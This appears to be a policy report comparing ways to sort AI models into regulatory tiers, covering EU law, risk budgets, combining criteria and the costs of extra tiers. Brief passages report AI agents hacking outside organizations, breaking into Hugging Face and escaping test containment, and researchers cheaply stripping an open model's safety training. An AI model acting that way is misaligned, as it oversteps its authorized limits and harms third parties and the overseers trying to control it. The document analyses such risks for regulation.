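Caputo and colleagues want developers to classify each model repeatedly. Before training starts, the developer assigns the model a preliminary tier, using a forecast based on its compute, data and design. The developer puts some safeguards in place at once, such as protection against theft. It then tests the model at intervals during pretraining, when pretraining ends, after later training, and after adding safeguards.

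A released model can move up a tier when a skilled new group of attackers appears, when someone discovers a new way around its safeguards, or when new tools make it more capable. Retesting every old model after each change would be expensive. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping models trained with similar amounts of compute and data and testing one from each group, although nobody yet knows whether new tools affect the models in a group in the same way.

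Reclassification works better for restricted models than for open ones. A company can tighten the filters on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. So before publishing a model's weights, a developer would need to allow for several years of improvements in tools and attacks.

### Risk budgets and mandatory safeguards

Under what Caputo and colleagues call a risk budget, society sets the acceptable level of harm. Once a model is in a tier, the company chooses safeguards to get below that level.

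The restricted model with a 5 percent chance of theft has an expected harm of $10.2 million, which would exceed a budget of $10 million, leaving safety margins aside. Better filters that halve the number of criminals who get through would cut the expected harm to $8.7 million, and better security that halves the chance of theft would cut it to $6.7 million. Either would meet the budget, so the company can choose the cheaper one and has a reason to develop even cheaper safeguards.

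Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards in each tier, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while the effects of safeguards are hard to measure, or if regulators don't trust companies to weigh cost against safety. They say some safeguards, such as protection against theft, may be worth requiring in any case. A regulator can check for a specific security measure more easily than it can check a company's claim to have halved the chance of theft.

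Neither approach helps if attackers can get around every available safeguard. Caputo and colleagues conclude that an extremely capable model might then be unacceptable whatever its developer does, and that the developer should not release it until better safeguards exist.

### Finer tiers inside the EU's upper tier

The EU already has a system of this kind within its upper tier for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of models with systemic risk.

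That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires providers to define their own "systemic risk tiers" for four specified risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For any other systemic risk they identify, providers may use different criteria if tiers don't suit it.

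The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, though providers may also use a model's behavior or estimates of risk. At least one tier for each risk must be above the model's current level. Providers must describe in advance the safeguards each tier will require. A provider with three tiers for each of the four risks could sort its models into 81 combinations of tiers, all within the law's single upper tier.

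These are mainly capability tiers, but the code adds a judgment about risk. Providers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be anything from the word "moderate" to a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. Providers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for improvements after testing, tests that didn't bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that users might defeat. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must reduce it before going ahead, and may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

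Providers must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made with other companies. They must explain their assumptions. Suppose a company sees a 60 percent chance of reaching the next tier within six months, but the security that tier requires takes nine months to build. The company would have to start building at once and be ready to delay the model.

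The code tells providers to use what they learn from released models to improve these forecasts. A forecast based only on laboratory tests could miss a new tool that lets users reach the next tier earlier than expected. At a July 17, 2026, meeting of the code's Signatory Taskforce, which the Commission's AI Office chairs, the office presented ways to use data on how people use a model to monitor it and assess its systemic risks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

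The meeting also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when competitors release potentially unsafe models. In CADE's account, such a clause covers cases where a company may consider making its own models more capable in response. A second CADE report, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, instead describes a company changing its approach to safety. In both accounts, the AI Office wanted companies to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. If companies used them freely, a tier's safeguards would depend on what competitors did, and the tier would no longer guarantee any particular level of protection.

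### Whether companies' tiers are comparable

Georgetown University's CSET, a research center on technology and security, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance. This requirement stops a company from relaxing its standards just before a release, but companies can still choose very different standards from one another.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) shows how hard it was that year to compare risk levels across companies. OpenAI's "High" level referred to a greater risk of severe harm through existing kinds of threat, and its "Critical" level referred to new kinds of threat. Anthropic used numbered thresholds and wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It shared its list of worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected organizations. An outsider could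 not tell whether a "High" model from OpenAI was more or less dangerous than a model at one of Anthropic's thresholds.

Shared wording would help a little. METR has published a template with sample definitions, including one for a cyber tier that covers models able to carry out attacks of a given sophistication on their own. Companies don't have to use it, though, and those that do may still test their models differently.

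The AI Office can compare providers' tiers more easily than the public can, because signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks and report on each model before release. It could ask every provider to classify the same few test results or incidents, which would quickly show whose tiers were stricter. It would still miss some companies, because a provider that hasn't signed can show compliance by other means without defining tiers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories, and xAI has signed the safety chapter, but Meta isn't on the list.

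Differences between companies also make it hard to estimate the total risk. If five companies each accept a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster, and the chances are independent, the public faces a yearly chance of almost 5 percent. Caputo and colleagues want standard methods partly so that governments can add up these risks. They also think the public and governments should decide how much risk to accept, since the companies have a commercial interest in the decision.

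### Novelli's scenarios

Scenarios can also make existing tiers more accurate without adding new ones. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, applied them to the EU's four levels for uses of AI, working from a draft of the Act. They complained that the draft relied on "static, coarse-grained factors", mainly the field in which a system works. Their alternative borrows from climate science and has four parts:

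- the hazard, such as biased training data;
- the exposure, meaning the people, property and rights that the system could affect;
- the vulnerability of those people, for example because of age or poverty;
- the response, meaning the laws and safeguards that already reduce the harm.

These factors can make one another worse. Novelli and colleagues describe a skin cancer diagnosis tool that makes mistakes because of biased data, in a country whose liability law doesn't clearly cover AI. The unclear law makes the risk of a wrong diagnosis more serious for patients. With better data and clearer law, the same tool might belong in a lower tier.

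Novelli and colleagues would keep the four levels but let a system's level vary with the circumstances. They would also check whether the duties attached to a level disproportionately harm other values, such as the system's benefits. An earlier version of the paper, *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, also suggested finer categories or subcategories, but the matching passage in the published version omits this.

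The method works better for a diagnostic tool than for a general-purpose model, which has far more possible scenarios. Even ten uses, five groups of affected people and four levels of protection would produce 200 scenarios to assess. Caputo and colleagues propose that regulators choose a core set of representative scenarios. This is more practical, but the set could miss a use that nobody thought of.

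### Safety benchmarks as evidence of risk

Some of the evidence for these estimates can come from safety benchmarks, which test how readily a model does something harmful. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, surveys them. For example, AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard with prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers, and keeps some prompts private so that developers can't train on them. Many models fail more than 10 percent of the time. In another test, OpenAI's MakeMePay, one AI tries to persuade another to hand over money.

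Vanschoren would use these benchmarks to catch dangerous models behind the frontier. The benchmarks are fairly mature for cybersecurity but at an early stage for manipulation and loss of control. One survey found 144 safety datasets, but many cover only narrow problems or contain unreliable questions written by AI models. For loss of control, Vanschoren cites METR's time horizon, which doesn't show whether a model would escape control if it could.

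A safety benchmark measures only part of what a regulator needs to estimate harm. In the earlier example, it could help estimate how many criminals get past the restricted model's filters, but not how many will try or how much damage they will do. For an open model, a high refusal rate is weak evidence of safety, because users can train the refusals away. Vanschoren therefore recommends combining benchmarks with red-teaming by human experts and monitoring after release.

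### When the error is wider than the tier

The main objection to tiers based on expected harm is that the estimates may be too uncertain to place a model in one. Caputo and colleagues accept that for some risks the numbers have "unacceptably large error bars". The errors also grow when an estimate has several parts. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a biological attack into five stages: forming the idea, acquiring the pathogen, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Suppose a model's effect on each stage is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of about

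3^√5 ≈ 12

in either direction. The highest plausible value is then about 136 times the lowest. If each tier covers a tenfold range of harm, the plausible values will fall in at least three tiers. If the experts make the same mistake at every stage, such as overrating terrorists' skills, the estimate could be off by a factor of 3^5, or 243.

One reply is that capability thresholds involve the same uncertainty but leave it unstated. A company that chooses a capability threshold without estimating the harm is still guessing how much harm is acceptable and when a model will cause it. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it decides to release a model, whether or not it writes that level down.

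Comparisons can also be more reliable than the estimates behind them. In the two-model example, there might be 2,000 criminals instead of 200, and an attack might cost $2 million instead of $20 million. The open model would still do 45 times as much expected harm as the restricted one, because each error changes both estimates by the same factor. A regulator could be fairly confident about which release needs stricter safeguards without knowing the right tier for either. But this works only when the models share the same uncertainties, so it is little help in comparing a model that is good at hacking with one that is good at biology.

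Better evidence can reduce the error. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. They also suggest asking different experts to assess each stage of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate toward a convenient answer. This is more promising for cyberattacks, which are common, than for biological attacks, which are rare.

Wider safety margins protect the public while the estimates remain poor, but they can be expensive. If estimates can be off by a factor of 12, a regulator that wanted to keep harm below $100 million would have to treat any model with estimated harm above about $8 million as if it exceeded that limit. Many of those models would face heavy duties unnecessarily.

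The regulator could instead use broader tiers. If each tier covered a thousandfold range of harm, a model near the middle would stay in its tier even if its estimated harm were wrong by a factor of 12. Critics who want finer tiers based on expected harm therefore need better estimates first, at least for risks such as biological weapons. In cybersecurity, where incidents are frequent and losses are easier to count, finer tiers may be possible much sooner.

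## Combining several criteria in one tier decision

Compute, capability and expected harm each miss dangers that another measure would catch. A regulator that uses several measures needs a way to combine them into one tier. It can count how many are high, base the tier on the highest one, add them up with weights, or judge them all together. The same measurements can put a model in different tiers, depending on the method.

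### Three invented models

Three invented models show how the rules differ:

- The **protein model** designs proteins as well as a human expert, including some that could serve as toxins. A start-up trained it with 10^24 FLOP, and a few thousand scientists use it.
- The **popular chatbot** is about as capable as GPT-4 was in 2023 and can't use tools. Its developer trained it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and 200 million people use it every month.
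- The **restricted agent** is one of the most capable models in existence and can work unaided for a day. Its developer trained it with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and offers it only to 200 vetted organizations.

Suppose a regulator scores each model from 0 to 1 on four criteria:

| | General capability | Danger in its worst field | Autonomy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
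| Popular chatbot | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Restricted agent | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If any score above 0.7 counts as high, the protein model and the chatbot have one high score each, and the agent has three. A rule that counts high scores therefore puts the protein model and the chatbot in the same tier, well below the agent. A rule that uses only the highest score puts all three models in the top tier, because each has a score of at least 0.9.

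A plain average gives the protein model 0.30, the chatbot 0.45 and the agent 0.73. If the upper tier starts at 0.4, it includes the chatbot and the agent but not the protein model. But if danger in the worst field gets half the weight and the other three criteria share the rest equally, the averages become 0.50, 0.37 and 0.78. Changing the weights alone makes the protein model and the chatbot swap tiers.

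Someone has to choose the weights and justify them, because they can't be derived from statistics. Hobbhahn and colleagues could derive weights from their data because benchmark results tend to rise together. A model's reach and its skill at designing toxins don't, and even if they did, the correlation wouldn't show how many extra users are as bad as a given amount of help with designing a toxin.

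With equal weights, the protein model would score only 0.33 even if its danger rating rose to the maximum, because its low scores on the other criteria pull the average down. Sometimes this is reasonable, since limited access to a model limits how many people can misuse it. It's much less reasonable to treat a model that can design toxins as safer because it can't write essays.

### Counting strong traits

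The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes a counting rule, under which an AI system's tier is the number of strong traits it has out of three.

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't. A system has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks the developer didn't train it for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. GPT-4 qualifies, but image generators don't. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

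| Tier | Duties for training | Duties for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming |
| 2 | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of the company's evidence that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | Official approval of a safety and security plan in advance | Official certification of a mathematical proof that the system meets its requirements, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |

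A separate rule bans any system that uses more than 10^27 FLOP in training, or more than 10^20 FLOP per second when running, until an international agreement lifts the cap. Reaching 10^20 FLOP per second would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at peak speed.

The Future of Life Institute puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, in Tier 1. AlphaFold is better than any human at its task, but it is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3 is also in Tier 1, because it could attempt many tasks but did them unreliably. OpenAI's o3 is in Tier 2, since it is general and can answer science questions at PhD level.

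The leading agents of late 2026 would almost certainly be in Tier 3. They are at least as general as o3 and more capable, and METR's time horizons for public models reach 27 hours. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took complex real-world actions without much oversight.

To deploy such an agent, a developer would have to prove mathematically that it will never resist being turned off. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute hoped that AI would soon write software that people could verify in this way, unlike the "black-box neural networks" then in use. Today's agents are still built on neural networks, so for now Tier 3 would probably amount to a ban on the best agents. The institute might not object, since it argues that controllable tools for specific problems can deliver almost all the benefits people expect from more general AI.

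The compute ban is close to taking effect too, since Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is just below 10^27 FLOP.

Counting traits makes sense if the danger comes mainly from their combination. An expert system that only answers questions depends on a person to act on its answers, and an autonomous vacuum cleaner lacks the skill to do much damage. A system with all three traits can do what a skilled person does, but faster and in many copies. The rule also takes account of how people use a model, so the same model might be in Tier 2 when it answers questions in a chat window and in Tier 3 when its developer gives it a computer and a day to work alone.

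However, the count ignores differences in degree once a trait is "strong", so an agent that barely qualifies as autonomous is subject to the same duties as one that can run for weeks. It also treats every trait as equally important, so a system whose one strong trait is designing toxins at an expert level gets the same count as GPT-3, which also had one.

### Letting the highest measure decide

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that one high measure should be enough. Their tiers determine who may use a system:

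- Tier 1, for learning, is open to everyone. Anonymous use is acceptable, and developers can publish the weights.
- Tier 2, for research and development, has controls that tighten as capability rises, such as registration, identity checks and records of use.
- Tier 3, for frontier AI, is open only to vetted organizations with a legitimate need. The provider logs every use and can withdraw access, and nobody may publish the weights.

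An evaluator rates each system on four axes. The capability axis combines training compute, benchmarks and tests of dangerous capabilities. Those tests count most at the line between Tiers 2 and 3. The autonomy axis runs from 0, for a system that only responds to prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it is deployed. The third axis is the potential harm in the field where people use the system, such as biological design or critical infrastructure. The fourth combines the system's declared purpose with evidence of its safety.

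Each axis points to a tier, and the highest one applies:

*T* = max(*T*_capability, *T*_autonomy, *T*_field, *T*_use and safety)

Suppose a coding agent is in Tier 2 on capability but works for long periods with authority to act on outside systems. That puts it at level 3 on the autonomy scale, which pushes it toward Tier 3. Calling it an educational tool doesn't prevent this, because a declared purpose can raise a system's tier but not lower it. A system may also go up a tier until its developer shows that its safeguards work.

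Toh and Jain are particularly worried about open weights. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Tests of the original model would be weak evidence about the altered version.

The rule suits dangers that don't depend on one another. A model that can help make a pathogen needs controls whether or not it can also write software. But every extra axis gives an evaluator another chance to rate a system too high. If each of four axes has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly putting a harmless system in a higher tier, the system has a 19 percent chance of ending up there. With ten axes, the chance is 40 percent.

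By late 2026, the rule would also put a great many systems in Tier 3, because developers now routinely let agents work for hours with authority over outside systems. Developers probably could no longer release a model like Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates power, and they rely on a broad Tier 2 and on access for vetted researchers to limit that. They don't set numerical cut-offs for the tiers and would leave the criteria to independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, and to an international standards body.

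### The Commission's judgment

The EU relies on judgment for models that don't cross its compute threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk after considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. There are seven:

1. the number of parameters;
2. the quality or size of the dataset;
3. the training compute, or related figures such as the cost, time or energy used for training;
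4. the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text;
5. tests of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
6. its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
7. the number of registered end users.

The Act doesn't weight the criteria or set a minimum number that a model must meet. An explanatory passage of the Act, in a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an "overall assessment". Only one of the seven criteria directly concerns what the model can do, while four describe how the developer built it and two concern its users. Counting criteria would therefore be a poor way to judge how dangerous a model is. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", which suggests that one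 strong reason may be enough.

Judgment lets the Commission respond to combinations that nobody foresaw, such as a small, efficient model that works well with a new set of tools. But a provider can't work out in advance which tier its model belongs in. The Commission says in its answers that it doesn't expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the upper tier's duties unless it has designated their models.

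The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again, and by then it may well have replaced the model. The Commission can also change the criteria in Annex XIII, and it must publish an up-to-date list of all models with systemic risk, with exceptions for trade secrets.

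The Commission may not have used this power yet. The scientific panel that can alert it to dangerous models has existed only since June 2026. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, reports the first enforcement actions and the panel's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, but mentions no designation.

### Reach as a second route to the upper tier

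Two of the criteria in Annex XIII concern reach, which can make even a mediocre model risky. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, attributes this risk mainly to bias. A chatbot might consistently favor one side of a political question, reinforce stereotypes about women or present American customs as the norm. Each conversation has only a small effect, but these effects add up over many conversations.

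Suppose a chatbot's slant on some issue changes the mind of one user in 1,000. That is 20 people if the chatbot has 20,000 users, but 200,000 people if it has 200 million, which could decide a close election.

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote doesn't, since otherwise almost every internet user would count. Every company that gives people access to the model, whether or not it developed the model, would report three figures each month:

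- registered users who sent the model more than *N* requests through an app or website;
- internet addresses that sent more than *N* requests without registration;
- users who sent more than *N* requests through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model.

*N* should be above 1, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. API figures alone would be far too low, because an app with three million users might connect to the model through a single account and appear as one user. The app's operator would therefore have to report its own users as well. The regulator would then add up the reports for each model. The total would count some people more than once, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

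They think a company should have to report once it has thousands of users, which would probably cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count toward a model's classification only when its total number of users was in the millions. Nobody knows the current totals, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting exact thresholds. They reject public figures such as downloads and search traffic because these don't show how many people use a model, and they reject surveys because people often don't know which model they are using. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

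The totals also depend on what counts as one model. A company could divide 200 million users among five versions and report 40 million for each. The Commission's rule for updated models would prevent this if all five came from the same pretraining run.

Röttger and colleagues consider harm from a model's reach less severe than harm from frontier capabilities, but they think it is "almost certainly" already happening. They leave open whether the EU should act on it. Acting on it would extend the upper tier to less capable models and require regulators to develop a second kind of expertise. In some countries, rules about bias would also be politically contentious.

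The upper tier's duties only partly address this danger. A provider can include tests for bias in its risk assessment, but protecting the model's weights against theft does nothing about a political slant. The law is also ambiguous, because an explanatory passage says that a model can present systemic risk through its reach alone, while the Act's definition requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a popular but less capable chatbot could use that definition to challenge a designation.

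### Regulating developers instead of models

A law can also attach duties to companies, as the revenue tests in California and New York partly do. If the duties depended only on the developer, every company above a certain size would have to meet the same standards for security, testing and internal oversight, whatever model it was working on.

The best argument for this approach is that some of the most important safety decisions come before there is a finished model to classify. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Huxiu reports that safety experts looking at the Hugging Face break-in found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communication during testing in May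 but let training continue. A rule requiring the company to stop and investigate would have had to apply during training, regardless of the finished model's eventual tier.

The questions that the EU's scientific panel helped write for OpenAI and Anthropic also concern the companies' conduct. They cover every case of a model escaping containment, any effects on the EU, and each company's changes to its safety practices.

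The AI Act covers some internal use. The European Commission counts a model as on the market if its developer's internal use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. This rule might cover a model that a company uses to run its customer service, but it would be harder to apply to one used only for the company's own research.

The best argument against regulating by developer is that a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its models. Röttger and colleagues reject revenue and number of employees as criteria for who should report, because a small company may serve many users. A small company can also build a dangerous specialist model, and as training becomes more efficient, more small companies will be able to build dangerous general-purpose ones.

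Revenue is an especially odd measure of size. A start-up that has raised $5 billion but has nothing to sell could train one of the world's most powerful models and still count as small in California. A test based on AI spending would catch that company but miss the start-up behind the protein model.

These arguments apply to different duties. Rules on security, training oversight and incident reporting fit the company, because the same staff and computers handle all its models. Rules on who may use a model, or whether the developer may publish its weights, have to depend on the model. Even the American state laws make this distinction to some extent, since Huxiu notes that their main disclosure duties begin only when a developer deploys a model.

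### Where the rules disagree

The table shows how each approach would classify the three invented models. It assumes that the chatbot and the agent are on sale in the EU, that the chatbot has at least 10,000 business users there, and that the agent's developer has more than $500 million in revenue. The weighted scores use the earlier cutoff of 0.4.

| Rule | Protein model | Popular chatbot | Restricted agent |
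|---|---|---|---|
| Counting traits (Future of Life Institute) | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 3 |
| Highest axis (Toh and Jain) | Tier 3 | Tier 2, possibly 3 | Tier 3 |
| Weighted score, equal weights | Lower tier | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| Weighted score, half the weight on danger | Upper tier | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| EU law | Probably neither tier | Lower tier, unless designated | Upper tier |
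| Compute and developer revenue (California) | No duties | No duties for this model | Heaviest duties |

Every rule puts the restricted agent in its top tier, but the requirements differ widely. Toh and Jain would require vetting and records of use, which the agent's developer may already have. The Future of Life Institute would require a mathematical proof that the developer probably can't provide. In the EU, restricting access wouldn't change the agent's tier, because the Commission generally doesn't let safety measures affect classification. Restricting access could still help the developer meet the duty to reduce risk.

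The approaches disagree about the protein model because they differ on whether one serious danger is enough to justify a higher tier. Toh and Jain treat it as enough when they list biological design among the fields that call for a higher tier. Under a rule that counts traits or weights all criteria equally, one danger isn't enough. The European Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it can't use its judgment to move the protein model up if the model isn't general-purpose. The same gap leaves ESM3 outside the upper tier.

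The chatbot's tier depends mostly on whether a rule includes reach at all. The Future of Life Institute's rule doesn't. Toh and Jain have no axis for reach either, but they list "mass communication at scale" among their high-risk fields. An evaluator who placed the chatbot in that field would have to put it in Tier 3 and limit it to vetted organizations, which would be far too strict for a slight political bias. In the EU, the Commission could designate the chatbot because of its reach, though the provider could challenge the decision.

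Even a perfect combining rule would sometimes impose the wrong duties, because models can belong in the same tier for different reasons. If the protein model and the chatbot both belong in an upper tier, the protein model needs controls on who can use it, while the chatbot needs regular tests for bias. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by attaching duties to each criterion separately, so that high reach triggers bias tests and high autonomy triggers monitoring. Four criteria, each rated high or low, produce 16 possible combinations, but the regulator would need to write only four sets of duties. It would still need a combining rule for dangers that arise only when traits occur together, such as those from an agent that has expert knowledge and can act on its own.

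## How many tiers a regulator can run

Finer tiers can be a bad idea even if they fit models better. For each line between tiers, the regulator has to decide which side a model is on, companies have to work out which rules apply to them, and someone has to settle disputes. The fourth premise of the case against coarse tiers is that better-drawn tiers would be worth the extra work.

### More lines, more errors

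Suppose again that models are spread evenly over a scale of risk from 0 to 1, and that lawmakers divide the scale into *k* equal tiers. This time the regulator's measurement of each model can be off by up to *e* in either direction, and every error in that range is equally likely.

Only models within *e* of a line can end up on the wrong side of it. A model right at the line has an even chance of doing so, and the chance falls steadily to zero at distance *e*, so it averages one in four. The band around each line is 2*e* wide, which means that each line misplaces *e*/2 of all models. With *k* − 1 lines, the share in the wrong tier is

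*e*(*k* − 1)/2

as long as *e* is no larger than the width of a tier. If *e* is 0.1, two tiers misplace 5 percent of models, three misplace 10 percent and five misplace 20 percent.

But a mistake also matters less when tiers are narrow, because neighboring tiers have similar duties. With perfect measurement, the mean squared mismatch between risk and duties was 1/(12*k*²). Measurement error adds *e*²(*k* − 1)/(3*k*). The table shows the total for *e* = 0.1.

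| Tiers | Models in the wrong tier | Mean squared mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.0115 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.0077 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.0060 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.0038 |

The mismatch keeps falling as tiers are added, so measurement error alone doesn't make extra tiers harmful. But it does make them a poor trade-off after the first few, because each new tier puts another 5 percent of models in the wrong tier, while the reduction in mismatch shrinks from 0.011 for the third tier to less than 0.002 for the fifth.

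Adding tiers increases disputes faster than it increases errors. Any provider whose model is within 0.1 of a line can plausibly argue that a better measurement would put it on the other side. With two tiers, 20 percent of models are that close to a line, rising to 40 percent with three tiers and 80 percent with five. Only the providers placed above the line, about half of this group, have a reason to complain, but with five tiers they still account for about 40 percent of all models.

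### Stopping just below a line

Companies also change their plans to stay below a threshold. The clearest evidence comes from French labor law, which requires firms with 50 or more workers to create a works council, set up a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and report detailed information on their employees to the Labor Ministry. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 workers and a sharp drop at 50. American firms showed no such bulge.

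They estimate that the French rules cost the affected firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages are partly rigid, as they are in France, and 1.3 percent if wages can fall freely. These figures depend heavily on the economic model, but the bulge is plain in the raw counts of firms.

A firm stays at 49 workers if the profit it gives up by staying small is less than the cost of the extra duties that start at 50. A firm whose ideal size is 52 gives up little by stopping at 49, so it stops there, while one whose ideal size is 200 grows and accepts the duties. If the jump in duties is bigger, firms with larger ideal sizes also stay at 49.

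The US Affordable Care Act shows how big the jump at a threshold can be. According to Garicano and colleagues, a firm with more than 50 full-time employees that offers no health coverage can owe $2,000 for each employee beyond the first 30. Hiring a 51st full-time employee could therefore cost such a firm $42,000 a year in penalties on top of the salary.

Several small jumps in duties may distort companies' decisions less than one big jump. Suppose that the profit a company loses by stopping short of its ideal size rises with the square of the shortfall, and that companies' ideal sizes are spread evenly. If lawmakers replace one line with four, each adding a quarter of the duties, the range of ideal sizes above each line for which companies stop short is half as wide as before. Across the four lines, twice as many companies stop short, but they lose half as much profit in total. If each line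 instead adds duties as heavy as the original line's, four times as many companies stop short and the total loss is four times as large.

Portugal, where labor law has several thresholds, loosely fits this pattern. According to Garicano and colleagues, Portuguese firms show no clear cluster at one size, yet another research team calculated that the rules had substantial effects on productivity. Spreading duties over many thresholds can make the distortion harder to see without removing it.

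An AI developer can stay below a compute line even more easily, by trimming its training run. The developer loses little by doing this, but the regulator can no longer assume that models just below the line are there by chance.

### What companies told the Bertelsmann study

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) examines how companies and civil society groups were coping with the AI Act, based on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants in September and October 2025. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. The sample is small and chosen for variety, so it can show what kinds of burden exist but not how common or expensive they are. Most of the complaints concern the Act's levels for uses of AI, not its tiers for models.

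Companies broadly liked the idea of sorting AI by risk but had trouble finding out which level their products were in. One interviewee couldn't tell whether her company's product was prohibited, high-risk or low-risk, and said the answer affected development time, resources and sales. Some companies avoided high-risk AI even when that lost them business, and some described their products in ways that made the rules seem less likely to apply. Tiplu, a health software company, reported being asked in tenders to promise that a product would meet all legal requirements "currently and in the future".

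The tiers for models caused a similar problem. A small legal technology company planned to fine-tune one model separately for each country and didn't know when a country's version would count as a new model. If a version did count as new, the company might lose the extra time the Act gives models already on the market. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model can also become its provider. BMW asked who would then take on duties that only the original developer can fulfill, such as disclosing how well the model resists cyberattack.

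Much of the burden would remain even with fewer tiers. N26, an online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with risk management rules that German banks already follow. Another company complained of having to write and constantly update 20 or 50 documents.

One proposal discussed in the interviews was to add categories between limited and high risk, so that fewer products would face the full set of duties. Michael Kolain, of the digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, objected that this meant "adding more complexity and legal uncertainty". An extra category would spare some companies the heaviest duties, but a company that can't tell which of two levels it is in is unlikely to find it easier to choose among three.

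### Kaplow on complex rules

*A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow, 1995) presents an economic model of this trade-off. Rules become complex because they distinguish between kinds of behavior with different consequences, which gives better control over what people do. But people must spend time and money to understand a complex rule before they act, courts must spend more to apply it, and some people will decide not to learn it.

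As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator adds a tier, 100 providers each spend $50,000 to find out whether it covers them, and the regulator spends $20,000 per provider to check. The tier then costs $7 million. If it leads ten providers to take precautions, and each provider's precautions prevent $1 million more in expected harm than they cost, society gains $3 million. If only five providers do so, society loses $2 million.

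Suppose 40 of the 100 providers never learn the rule, and the ten who would have changed their behavior are spread evenly among all 100. The cost falls to $5 million and the benefit to $6 million, so the gain shrinks from $3 million to $1 million. Small companies are probably the most likely not to learn it. A founder told Hacker and colleagues that a start-up making high-risk products has to hire a regulatory officer on day one.

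So an extra tier is worth adding only if it changes behavior enough to justify the added complexity. A tier that requires tests the leading companies already run would mostly add paperwork for them, though it could still change what a careless competitor does. Kaplow also finds that the right amount of complexity depends on whether people report their own conduct. That matters in the EU, where providers must notify the Commission themselves when a model crosses the compute threshold. Every company near a threshold has to understand it, including those that turn out to be below it.

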